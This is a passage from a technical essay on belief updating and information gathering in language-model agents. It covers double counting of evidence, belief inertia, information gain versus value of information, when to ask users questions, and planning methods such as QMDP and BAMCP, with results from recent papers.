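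Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer first on expert games and then, without the expert, on its own games. The task was to open a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings never changed, and the last five were random in each game. The experts knew the whole code, so the model learned to expect the lock to open as soon as it had set the last five switches. The researchers measured this overconfidence as the KL divergence between the predicted and true chances of success. Training on the model's own games, including its failures, reduced the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned that it might be wrong, but it still didn't know the code, so its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

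They also found a related error, in which an agent treats its first move as evidence about how well it will play later. In one of their games, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses. When players choose at random, only a third of the winners start with diamonds. A model that imitates those winners will therefore start with hearts two-thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with diamonds. Repeated training on the model's own successful games removes this error too.

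Current assistants are trained extensively on their own outputs, which should reduce self-delusion, but Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in real conversations, and it flagged 14.3% for wrongly carrying something over from earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for a different plotting method and the model kept a setting that belonged to the old one. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, the error disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because filler contains no earlier answer to carry over.

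In a more informative test, users revealed math problems piece by piece, and models regained some of their lost accuracy when their own earlier replies were removed from the log. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) attributes such losses to early misreadings of the task, which stay in the log and keep influencing the model after the user has supplied enough information to correct them. The experiments don't show whether the models treated their earlier replies as evidence or simply copied them.

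### Counting the same evidence twice

In the CSV example, a failed load with commas lowered the belief in "comma" from 0.67 to 0.10. Suppose the agent later rereads that output and treats it as a second failure. The belief becomes

$$\frac{0.05\times0.10}{0.05\times0.10+0.90\times0.63+0.90\times0.27}\approx0.006$$

The mistake also makes the agent slow to revise its belief. If the first line of the file then suggests a comma, the belief should return to 0.67, but this agent's belief rises only to 0.10.

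The same information can enter a log more than once when an agent reopens a file, quotes an error message in its reasoning or saves a summary. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that has repeatedly rewritten an old recommendation for keto bars into its memory. When the user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables, the copies crowd out a correction and change the agent's choice.

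Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured double counting by comparing models' answers with exact beliefs. Each prompt contained six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt gave all the probabilities and identified the source of every report. In one condition, the three reports from a source always agreed because they repeated the same information, so together they should have counted as one. The table shows how much weight the models gave them. The last column gives the belief that this weight implies for one source, starting from even odds.

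| Model | Weight of three copies, in reports | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.4 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-27b | 5.5 | 0.97 |

The two strongest models solved the problem, but they had unusually complete information. Opus 5.5 matched the exact belief in all 998 cases when it had exact figures for dependence, but in 319 when Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with verbal descriptions. Opus 5.5 could also reason before answering, while Haiku 5.5 had its thinking mode off.

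Telling the model to count each source once reduced Haiku 5.5's mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were copies, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent. Opus 5.5 followed the instruction perfectly, and its error on independent reports rose from almost zero to 0.044. Three independent reports from one source should get three times the weight of one, but a model that follows the instruction ignores two of them.

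Removing duplicate text can discard evidence, since two identical lines may record separate observations. For example, rerunning an unreliable test gives new evidence even if the result is the same, while rereading its old output does not. A harness can mark the difference by giving each observation an identifier and attaching the same identifier to every later quotation or summary of it.

How a log is divided into records also affects how much its content influences a model. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested six public models and found that splitting the same content into more records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging separate records reduced it by 9 to 32 points. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train against such effects, using matched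 transcripts to teach the model to keep its prediction unchanged after a relayed copy but revise it after new evidence.

### Order, wording and early guesses

Two logs that contain the same tiger reports in different orders should lead to the same action, but a language model may act differently on them. In the record-grouping experiments, the effect of regrouping depended substantially on the order of the records.

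Wording can matter too, although it may have little effect on strong models when the evidence is clearly labeled. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the answers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol differed by at most 0.0006 between an exact copy of a report and a paraphrase. The wording of an agent's own reasoning may have more influence. When Okcu and colleagues edited the reasoning text of agents in a grid world, the agents' preferred actions changed strongly. Changes in whether the agents' stated beliefs were correct explained only a small share of their revised actions.

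#### Belief inertia

An agent can also keep an early belief that its latest observation plainly contradicts. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), Wang, Leong and colleagues call this failure "belief inertia" and study it in simulated households. One of their agents saw a knife on a table and then wrote that it still needed to find a knife.

To measure it, they added a yes-or-no question to the log, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and read the model's scores (logits) $\ell$ for the two answers. They subtracted the scores for the same question with no log, which removes any general leaning toward yes or no:

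$$A=y\,\big[(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{with log}}-(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{without log}}\big]$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ if the true answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no, so a positive $A$ means the agent leans toward the true answer. The probe's output matched the agent's next written thought in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% of cases where it implied "yes".

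Wang and colleagues applied the probe to 100 cases in which trained agents had ignored an observation in ALFWorld. $A$ was close to zero before the action and strongly negative after it, before the agent saw the result. Seeing the result raised $A$ only slightly, leaving it negative. The wrong belief therefore formed when the agent acted, which resembles self-delusion. But an action can also change the world, so the agent may instead have predicted the action's effect badly and kept that prediction after seeing the result.

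When the researchers added a correct description of the current state to the log, $A$ became positive and the agents succeeded more often. Inertia still appeared in 95% of the cases when only the last two turns were visible, so a long log was not the main cause. All 100 cases were failures to begin with, so these figures describe how the failure works but don't measure how common it is.

Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down what it expected from its last action, compare this with what it observed, and revise a short written belief. The table shows success rates on unfamiliar tasks without and with the method.

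| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The gains are large for the small trained models, but for DeepSeek V3.2 they are one to five extra tasks per benchmark, which could be chance. The method also replaces most of the log with a summary, which may explain much of the improvement. MEM1, which summarizes the log but has no step for checking expectations, reached 64.9% on the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. The "expectation" is also not a true forecast, because the model writes it after receiving the new observation.

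### Checks for an agent's log

A builder can test for these errors by changing a saved log in ways that should not affect the belief, then asking the agent for its probabilities and its next action. Sampling alone can change the answers, so the builder should first ask the same questions several times with the unchanged log to see how much the answers vary. Probabilities are more useful than actions because a tiny change in belief can change the action when two options are almost equally good.

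- **Reorder the observations.** The belief should stay the same if the hidden variable is fixed. Observations from before and after an action that changes the environment must keep their order.
- **Repeat or paraphrase an observation.** The copy should carry the original's identifier. If the agent becomes more confident, it is counting the evidence twice.
- **Remove the agent's guesses.** The actions and tool outputs should stay, because an output often makes sense only alongside the action that produced it. The builder can also swap a guess for a different one, such as "tabs" for "semicolons", and see whether the belief follows.
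- **Ask about a surprising result.** A yes-or-no question right after a contradictory observation can reveal belief inertia.

Removing guesses from the transcript may also remove useful work. Huang and colleagues found that omitting all of a model's earlier replies slightly reduced the quality of its answers in real conversations, but one-sentence summaries often worked as well as the full replies.

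An agent that ignores all evidence would pass the first three checks, so the builder should also add a new, independent observation and confirm that the belief moves by about the right amount.

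## Choosing what to observe next and when to stop

A coding agent that doesn't know where a bug is can read a file, run a test or ask the user, and each takes time. To choose well, it needs to score each possible observation before making it. Two such scores, expected information gain and value of information, can rank the same observations in opposite orders.

### Information gain and value of information

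Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief $b$, in bits:

$$H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known fact has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a question or test $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after seeing the result $o$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(b)-\sum_o P(o\mid q,b)\,H(b_{q,o})$$

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) credits this measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. The formula contains only beliefs, with no actions or payoffs.

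Value of information adds the payoffs. If $U(\theta,a)$ is the payoff of taking the final action $a$ when the truth is $\theta$, then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_o P(o\mid q,b)\,\max_a\sum_\theta b_{q,o}(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)\;-\;\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

The first term is the reward the agent expects if it sees the result before acting, and the second is the reward it expects if it acts now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Howard.

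Suppose a bug is in file A with probability 0.8 or in file B with probability 0.2. The agent can fix only one file, and a correct fix earns a reward of 1.

| Observation | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| A fifty-fifty fact that has nothing to do with the bug | 1 bit | 0 |
| A perfect test of the bug's location | 0.72 bits | 0.2 |
| A test of the location that is right 70% of the time | 0.08 bits | 0 |

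The irrelevant fact provides the most information but is worth nothing. The perfect test raises the chance of a correct fix from 0.8 to 1, so it is worth 0.2. The 70% test is relevant to the bug but is also worth nothing, because the agent fixes A whatever the test reports. A report of "A" raises the agent's belief in A to 0.90, and a report of "B" only lowers it to 0.63.

A designer can avoid the first problem by measuring only the entropy of the bug's location, which makes the gain from the irrelevant fact zero, but the weak test still has a positive gain. A single test of this bug is useful by itself only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Above that level the agent should follow the report, so a test with accuracy $r$ is worth $r-0.8$. Weaker tests can still be useful together, as in the tiger problem. Two independent 70% tests that both pointed to B would change the fix, though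 one alone would not.

The value of an observation also depends on the stakes. If the reward for a correct fix were 10, the perfect test would be worth 2, but its information gain would still be 0.72 bits. Information gain can therefore rank observations but can't determine when an agent should stop, because there is nearly always something left to learn. It works best when finding the truth is the whole task, or when nobody knows yet which decisions will depend on the answer.

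### Choosing questions by information gain

BED-LLM applies Lindley's measure to questions that a language model asks. "BED" stands for Bayesian experimental design, the field that grew out of this measure. In Twenty Questions, the method takes five steps each turn.

1. The language model proposes a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the answers so far. The program then has the model check each one against every earlier answer and discards any that make an answer too unlikely. Hypotheses from the last turn stay if they fit the newest answer. The program removes duplicates and gives the remaining hypotheses equal probability.
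2. The model reads the hypotheses and proposes questions that would split them into roughly equal groups.
3. For each question and each hypothesis, the program reads the probability of every answer from the model's output and calculates the expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the question and the answer to the history.

If only one hypothesis is left, the agent guesses it.

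The third step uses an equivalent form of the formula that is easier to compute. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)\approx H\Big[\frac1N\sum_n p(o\mid\theta_n,q)\Big]-\frac1N\sum_n H\big[p(o\mid\theta_n,q)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the truth. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which the agent knows the target is a man born in the 20th century, and its hypotheses include Barack Obama, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley.

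| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The agent can't predict the answer to the question about metal, but it couldn't predict it even if it knew the target was Obama, so it would learn almost nothing about who the target is from the answer. Several earlier systems assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer. That assumption removes the second term, so the metal question looks nearly as good as the one about Europe.

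#### Results

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, with another language model answering the questions. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask good questions. They also changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the percentage of targets that GPT-4o identified, with standard errors of up to 5 points.

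| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes each question directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model reasons first, then writes a question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, counting only uncertainty about the answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by judgment | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM, but the model estimates beliefs after each possible answer | 70 | 55 | 26 |
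| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Checking hypotheses against earlier answers made the largest difference for animals and things. GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted those answers, and calculating information gain from such hypotheses worked worse than not calculating it at all. For things, the second-largest drop in performance came from asking the model for a new belief after each possible answer. Estimating the probability of "yes" for a given animal is much simpler than estimating a distribution over every possible animal.

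In a second test, which had no clear right answers, the agent asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten films. The simulated user rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those of a directly prompted model, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Choosing questions only by how uncertain their answers were did no better than direct prompting in this test. Because the ratings came from a simulated user, the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

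#### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and Filbry and colleagues later found that a single prompt to a reasoning model could match BED-LLM at Twenty Questions. That doesn't show that a single prompt is enough for harder subjects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose biology experiments, with results taken from real data. In each of 1,536 episodes, the agent had a hypothesis, such as "this drug makes this gene less active in these cancer cells", and 16 related experiments. It chose one experiment at a time and saw the result.

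To estimate an experiment's information gain, their system uses a trained simulator to write two possible results, one that supports the claim the experiment directly tests and one that doesn't. A second model, Ibis0, estimates the probability of the main hypothesis given each result. The system then averages the entropies of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each result is. Ibis0 is Qwen3-30B-A3B with extra training that rewards accurate probabilities.

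The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average. When models were prompted to choose directly, their first experiment removed at most 0.062 bits, even with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and a random experiment removed 0.023 bits. Ibis0 chose no better than the other models when prompted directly, so its better probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate the gain.

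The real advantage is probably smaller than these numbers. Igoe and colleagues used a version of Ibis0 to measure how much uncertainty was removed, and this measure favors a method that uses Ibis0 to choose. When they instead measured how much probability the belief put on the correct answer, the calculated choices did only slightly better than Opus 5's. On the drug experiments, the best prompted models tied with the calculation even in bits of uncertainty removed.

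### Searching a house

*Align While Search* uses information gain to choose where to look for an object. Its agent stores general guesses about the household as text, such as "mugs often appear near the sink", along with a probability for each type of location, such as cabinets and countertops. Before each move, the language model simulates what the agent might see in each place, revises the guesses accordingly and turns them into new probabilities. The agent goes where the expected drop in entropy is largest.

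In the simplest kind of search, this calculation is unnecessary. Suppose the object is in exactly one place, and looking there reveals only whether it is there. Checking a place with probability $p$ then has an expected information gain of

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If three places have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gains from looking in them are 1.00, 0.88 and 0.72 bits. The most likely place always has the highest gain, so an agent that looks there first makes the same choice as one that maximizes gain. The two rules can differ only if a look also reveals something else, such as how tidy the household is, or if the estimates contain errors.

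In the experiments, an agent that updated its belief and always checked the most likely place succeeded 82.4% of the time and took 11.7 steps on average. Choosing by information gain raised success to 87.4% but increased the average to 13.8 steps. An agent that never updated its initial belief succeeded 82.8% of the time, so updating alone shortened the search but did not raise success.

With Llama-3.1-70B, the full method completed 76.0% of ALFWorld tasks. The best competing method, ReflAct, which has the model reflect on its state and goal at each step, completed 60.5%. With GPT-4, ReflAct completed 93.3% and the full method 90.0%. The calculation also relies on the language model to generate plausible hypothetical observations. Smaller models such as Mistral-7B often couldn't do this reliably, and their rankings of places barely changed as they searched.

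### Asking the user or acting

Asking a question takes the user's time and attention, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop. In many systems, the agent asks until its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 90%. This rule ignores the stakes, and a designer has to tune the threshold for every task.

Dong and colleagues (January 2026) instead have the agent estimate the value of each candidate question, $\mathrm{VOI}(q)$, and subtract a fixed penalty $c$. The agent asks the question with the highest $\mathrm{VOI}(q)-c$ if this is positive, and otherwise acts on its current belief. All the probabilities come from the language model, which gives the likelihood of each possible user intention, predicts the answer under each intention, and then gives an updated belief for each possible answer. BED-LLM did worse when it prompted the model for updated beliefs in this way, though Dong and colleagues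 made the task easier by giving the model a fixed list of possibilities.

One example shows the effect of stakes by comparing an agent that calculated value with one that stopped at 90% confidence. Identifying an animal was worth 1 point, identifying a disease was worth 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In the animal game, the agent that calculated value stopped after 8 questions with the correct answer, though it was only 55% confident, while the threshold agent went on to question 17. In the diagnosis task, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions with the wrong disease, while the other agent went on to question 13 and got it right.

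The overall results are more mixed. Dong and colleagues compared their agent with four simpler methods, tuned separately for each cost. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the animal and diagnosis tasks combined.

| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

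When the penalty for asking was highest, the best rival asked no questions, and the agent that calculated the value of asking did worse than this rival. That agent asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty, so if its probabilities were accurate, it couldn't expect to lose by asking. The losses therefore suggest that Gemini overestimated how much the answers would help, although chance may also have played a part. The exact margins are also uncertain, because the paper's detailed results give a score of 7.38 for what appears to be the same setting as the 8.64 in the table.

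With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, asking every available question scored 14.40 and the value calculation scored 14.14. When the penalty is that small, there is little to gain by stopping early. At a penalty of 0.05, the calculation scored 9.07 and the best alternative scored 8.30. In online shopping with vague instructions, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with the calculation as with a tuned threshold, and at the higher penalty it did slightly better by asking nothing. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require tuning a threshold first.

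An agent can also get information by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a setting in which the user corrects an off-topic answer and the agent may try again. The prompt states that the agent can therefore answer sooner. A wrong answer is then about as bad as asking a question, and a right one finishes the task. This approach doesn't work for actions the agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

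### When in a long task to ask

The value of an answer also depends on what the agent has already done. An agent might spend 30 steps on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this loss with a simple bound:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(t)\le\mathrm{VOI}(0)\,\big(1-C(t)\big)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing fact. The bound assumes the agent can't undo those actions.

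In May 2026, they measured the effect by running agents on 84 tasks with incomplete instructions. In each run, they supplied the missing information after the agent had taken a set share, from 10% to 90%, of the number of actions it usually needed with full instructions. The agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks with software tools, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs.

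| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: the goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MCP-Atlas: an input, such as the data source | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: the goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: an input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: a constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

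On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early almost made up for the missing instructions, but learning it late didn't help. The value of learning the inputs fell more slowly with delay, perhaps because the agent could find some of them by exploring.

On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs and constraints still raised success well above the level without it, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent can often rewrite code, so it loses less of its early work. Some of the repairs also took only one action, so all five injection points fell in the same place and timing looked less important. The evidence that late answers do harm is weak even on MCP-Atlas, where the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 for inputs amounts to about two of 28 combinations of task and model.

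A third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, revealed little about timing because the agents mostly failed even with full instructions. Gulati and colleagues also used it to see when models ask without being told to. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude finished more tasks than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to better questions.

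The safest reading for designers is that an agent should confirm the goal before it starts, especially if its actions are hard to reverse. If an input is missing, the agent can look for it first and ask only if it can't find it.

### Working out when to stop

For small problems, the best stopping rule can be calculated exactly. Calibrate-Then-Act (Ding et al., February 2026) uses a version of the Pandora's box problem. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

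Backward induction solves the puzzle by starting with the smallest case. With one box left, the prize must be there, so the position is worth 1. With two boxes, let $p$ be the larger probability. Committing is worth $p$. Checking either box reveals where the prize is, so the agent then gets it for certain, but at the discounted value $\gamma$. The agent should check when

$$\gamma>p$$

This is the bug example in another form. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a perfect test is worth 0.2, so checking is worthwhile if the loss from discounting is smaller than that.

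For a larger set of boxes $S$, the agent needs to consider only the most likely box $i^*$, whose probability is $q$. If it checks that box and finds it empty, it faces the same problem with one box fewer:

$$V(S)=\max\big\{\,q,\;\gamma\big(q+(1-q)\,V(S\setminus\{i^*\})\big)\big\}$$

The main text of the paper gives a shorter rule for any number of boxes: commit if the largest probability is above $\gamma$, and otherwise check. This doesn't agree with the formula above, which comes from the paper's own appendix. Take three equally likely boxes and a discount of 0.4. The shorter rule says to check, since 0.333 is below 0.4. If the agent checks and finds the box empty, two boxes remain with a probability of 0.5 each, and committing to one (0.5) beats a second check (0.4). Checking first is therefore worth

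$$0.4\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23\times0.5\right)\approx0.267$$

while committing at once is worth 0.333. The shorter rule costs the agent a fifth of its expected reward.

The rule correctly has the agent commit when the largest probability is above $\gamma$, because no plan that begins with a check can be worth more than $\gamma$. But it can be wrong to have the agent check when the largest probability is below $\gamma$. With two boxes, one check identifies the right box, but with three the agent may still have to guess or check again. For three equally likely boxes, checking is better than committing only when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because Ding and colleagues graded the agents against the formula in the appendix.

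### Giving the agent its probabilities

A stopping rule requires probabilities, and a language model's estimates of them may be poor. Calibrate-Then-Act estimates them separately, writes them into the prompt and lets the model choose the action. Ding and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the box task and two more realistic tasks.

In the first, the agent answers factual questions and can retrieve a document before answering, but retrieving multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. If the agent's chance of being right is $p_0$ without the document and $p_1$ with it, the agent should retrieve when $\gamma p_1>p_0$. For example, with $p_0=0.30$ and $p_1=0.58$, it should retrieve if $\gamma=0.6$ but not if $\gamma=0.5$. Because the decision depends heavily on $p_0$, Ding and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-8B's stated confidence with their correction curve before using it as $p_0$.

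The other task is the file-reading problem from the CSV example. The agent can test one feature of the format at a time or run code that reads the file, and each test or run discounts the reward. The table shows the average reward with and without the estimated probabilities.

| Task | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Three boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Questions with optional retrieval | 0.283 | 0.293 |
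| File reading, prompting only | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| File reading, after reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The best possible average for the boxes was 0.649, and the agent followed the optimal policy in 94% of games. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since an agent without the probabilities couldn't know which box was most likely. But the probabilities alone weren't enough. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B followed the optimal policy in only 20% of games with the same probabilities in its prompt.

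The gains on the other two tasks were small. For the trained agent on the file-reading task, the improvement was statistically significant only when running code cost no more than a test. The change in behavior was clearer. Without the probabilities, the trained agent always tested the format before running any code, whatever the costs, but with them it sometimes ran code first when doing so had a low cost.

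In the CSV example, whether the agent should print the first line before choosing a delimiter depends on the costs of printing and of running the loader. The agent needs 1.43 loader runs on average if it tries delimiters in order of their prior probability, and 1.12 if it prints the first line before choosing. At 0.10 per run, printing saves 0.031, more than its cost of 0.02. At 0.05 per run, printing would save only 0.015, so the agent should go straight to the loader.

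An agent can do worse with poor probability estimates than with none. When Ding and colleagues replaced the file-format estimates with equal probabilities for every option, the average reward fell to 0.251. It fell to 0.203 when they gave the agent 95% confidence in wrong options. The trained agent earned 0.259 without any estimates.

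## Planning several steps ahead under uncertainty

In the bug example, a single 70%-accurate test is worth nothing, but two can be worth running. If the tests err independently and both point to file B, the belief in B rises from 0.2 to 0.58, so the agent should fix B instead of A. The chance that the bug is in B and both tests point there is $0.2\times0.7^2=0.098$. The chance that the bug is in A and both tests wrongly point to B is $0.8\times0.3^2=0.072$. Switching to B after two such reports therefore raises the chance of fixing the right file by $0.098-0.072=0.026$, which is the value of the pair of tests before costs.

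An agent that follows a myopic rule never runs the first test, so it never gets to the second. A well-known example is the knowledge gradient, which measures how much a single observation would improve the agent's next choice. Russo and Van Roy (2014) note in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that an agent using this rule may choose a suboptimal action in every period, however long it runs.

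### Working backward through hyperstates

The Bellman equation over hyperstates avoids this mistake. With $n$ moves left, it becomes

$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,b,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V_{n-1}(s',b')\Big]$$

where $R(s,b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $b'$ is the updated belief. In the bug example, $s$ holds the reports so far. Suppose each test costs 0.01 and the agent can run at most two before it makes its one fix. The calculation starts from the end.

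- **After a first report of "B".** The belief in A is 0.63, so fixing A now is worth 0.63. If the agent tests again, it should fix whichever file the second test names, and it will be right 70% of the time. That is worth $0.70-0.01=0.69$, so it should test again.
- **After a first report of "A".** The belief in A is 0.90. A contrary second report would only bring it back to 0.80, so the agent should fix A now.
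- **At the start.** The first test reports "A" with probability 0.62 and "B" with probability 0.38. Testing is worth $-0.01+0.62\times0.903+0.38\times0.69\approx0.812$, and fixing A at once is worth 0.800.

The agent should therefore run the first test, even though its result alone can't change which fix the agent chooses. Under the best plan, the agent runs the second test only if the first one points to B, so it runs 1.38 tests on average. An agent that always ran both tests would keep less than half of the gain.

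Planning further ahead helps more. If the agent may run up to three independent tests, the best plan is worth 0.83, and with no limit it is worth about 0.90. But each extra step multiplies the number of possible futures to consider, so designers use approximations.

### Sixteen doors and a map

A second example shows what the approximations lose. An agent's task is to find a prize in as few turns as possible. The prize is equally likely to be behind any of 16 doors, and on each turn the agent can open one door or read a map that shows where the prize is. The Bayes-optimal agent reads the map and then opens the right door, which takes two turns. An agent that only opens doors needs 8.5 turns on average.

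#### QMDP

The cheapest approximation is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. The designer first solves the task as if the agent could see everything. This gives a value $Q^*(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterward. The agent then picks the action with the highest average under its belief:

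$$\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

The lecture slides *Partial Observability* point out that QMDP implicitly assumes all uncertainty disappears after one step. In the door example, an agent using QMDP expects to know the prize's location next turn whatever it does now. It therefore expects to need two turns in total if it reads the map first, but only $1+\tfrac{15}{16}\approx1.94$ turns on average if it opens a door, because the guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. As a result, the agent opens doors until it finds the prize.

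According to the slides, QMDP can still work surprisingly well. In the tiger problem, it gives the optimal policy, and so does choosing by immediate reward. But the QMDP agent listens only because listening lets it put off the choice for a small penalty. If it could also wait without penalty, it would wait forever.

#### Tree search over sampled hypotheses

Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP), the method of Guez and colleagues, does look several steps ahead. Before each real action, it runs many simulations.

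1. The program draws one hypothesis from the current belief.
2. It simulates a sequence of actions and uses that hypothesis to generate the results. At each simulated history $h$, it picks the action with the highest value of
$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$
where $Q$ is the action's average return so far, $N(h)$ and $N(h,a)$ count the earlier visits, and the constant $c$ sets how widely the search spreads.
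3. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds it and finishes the simulation with a simple default policy.
4. It updates the averages of all the actions along the way.

The program gets correct beliefs during the search without applying Bayes' rule. Suppose 1,000 simulations of the bug example begin with a test. In about 800 of them the bug is in A, and 240 of those produce a false report of "B". In the other 200 the bug is in B, and 140 produce a true report of "B". Of the 380 simulations in the branch for "B", 63% have the bug in A, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. Guez and colleagues took this method, root sampling, from POMCP, an earlier planner for POMDPs. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a proof, which requires that the simulated choices depend only on the simulated history. If they depended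 on the drawn hypothesis, the simulated agent would always fix the right file and would have no reason to test.

Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. In a 10-by-10 grid with up to one second of planning per move, its average score was 32.7, compared with 21.8 for the best competing algorithm.

BAMCP is approximate, needs a simulator for every hypothesis, and can require many simulations. In the bug example, the search has to distinguish 0.812 from 0.800 using simulations that each end in success or failure, which takes roughly 8,000 simulations of each option. A short program can run them in well under a second, but a language model that had to predict every result would need thousands of calls for one decision. Tree search therefore suits agents whose language model writes the simulator once, as in POMDP Coder, better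 than agents whose language model acts as the simulator.

#### Posterior sampling

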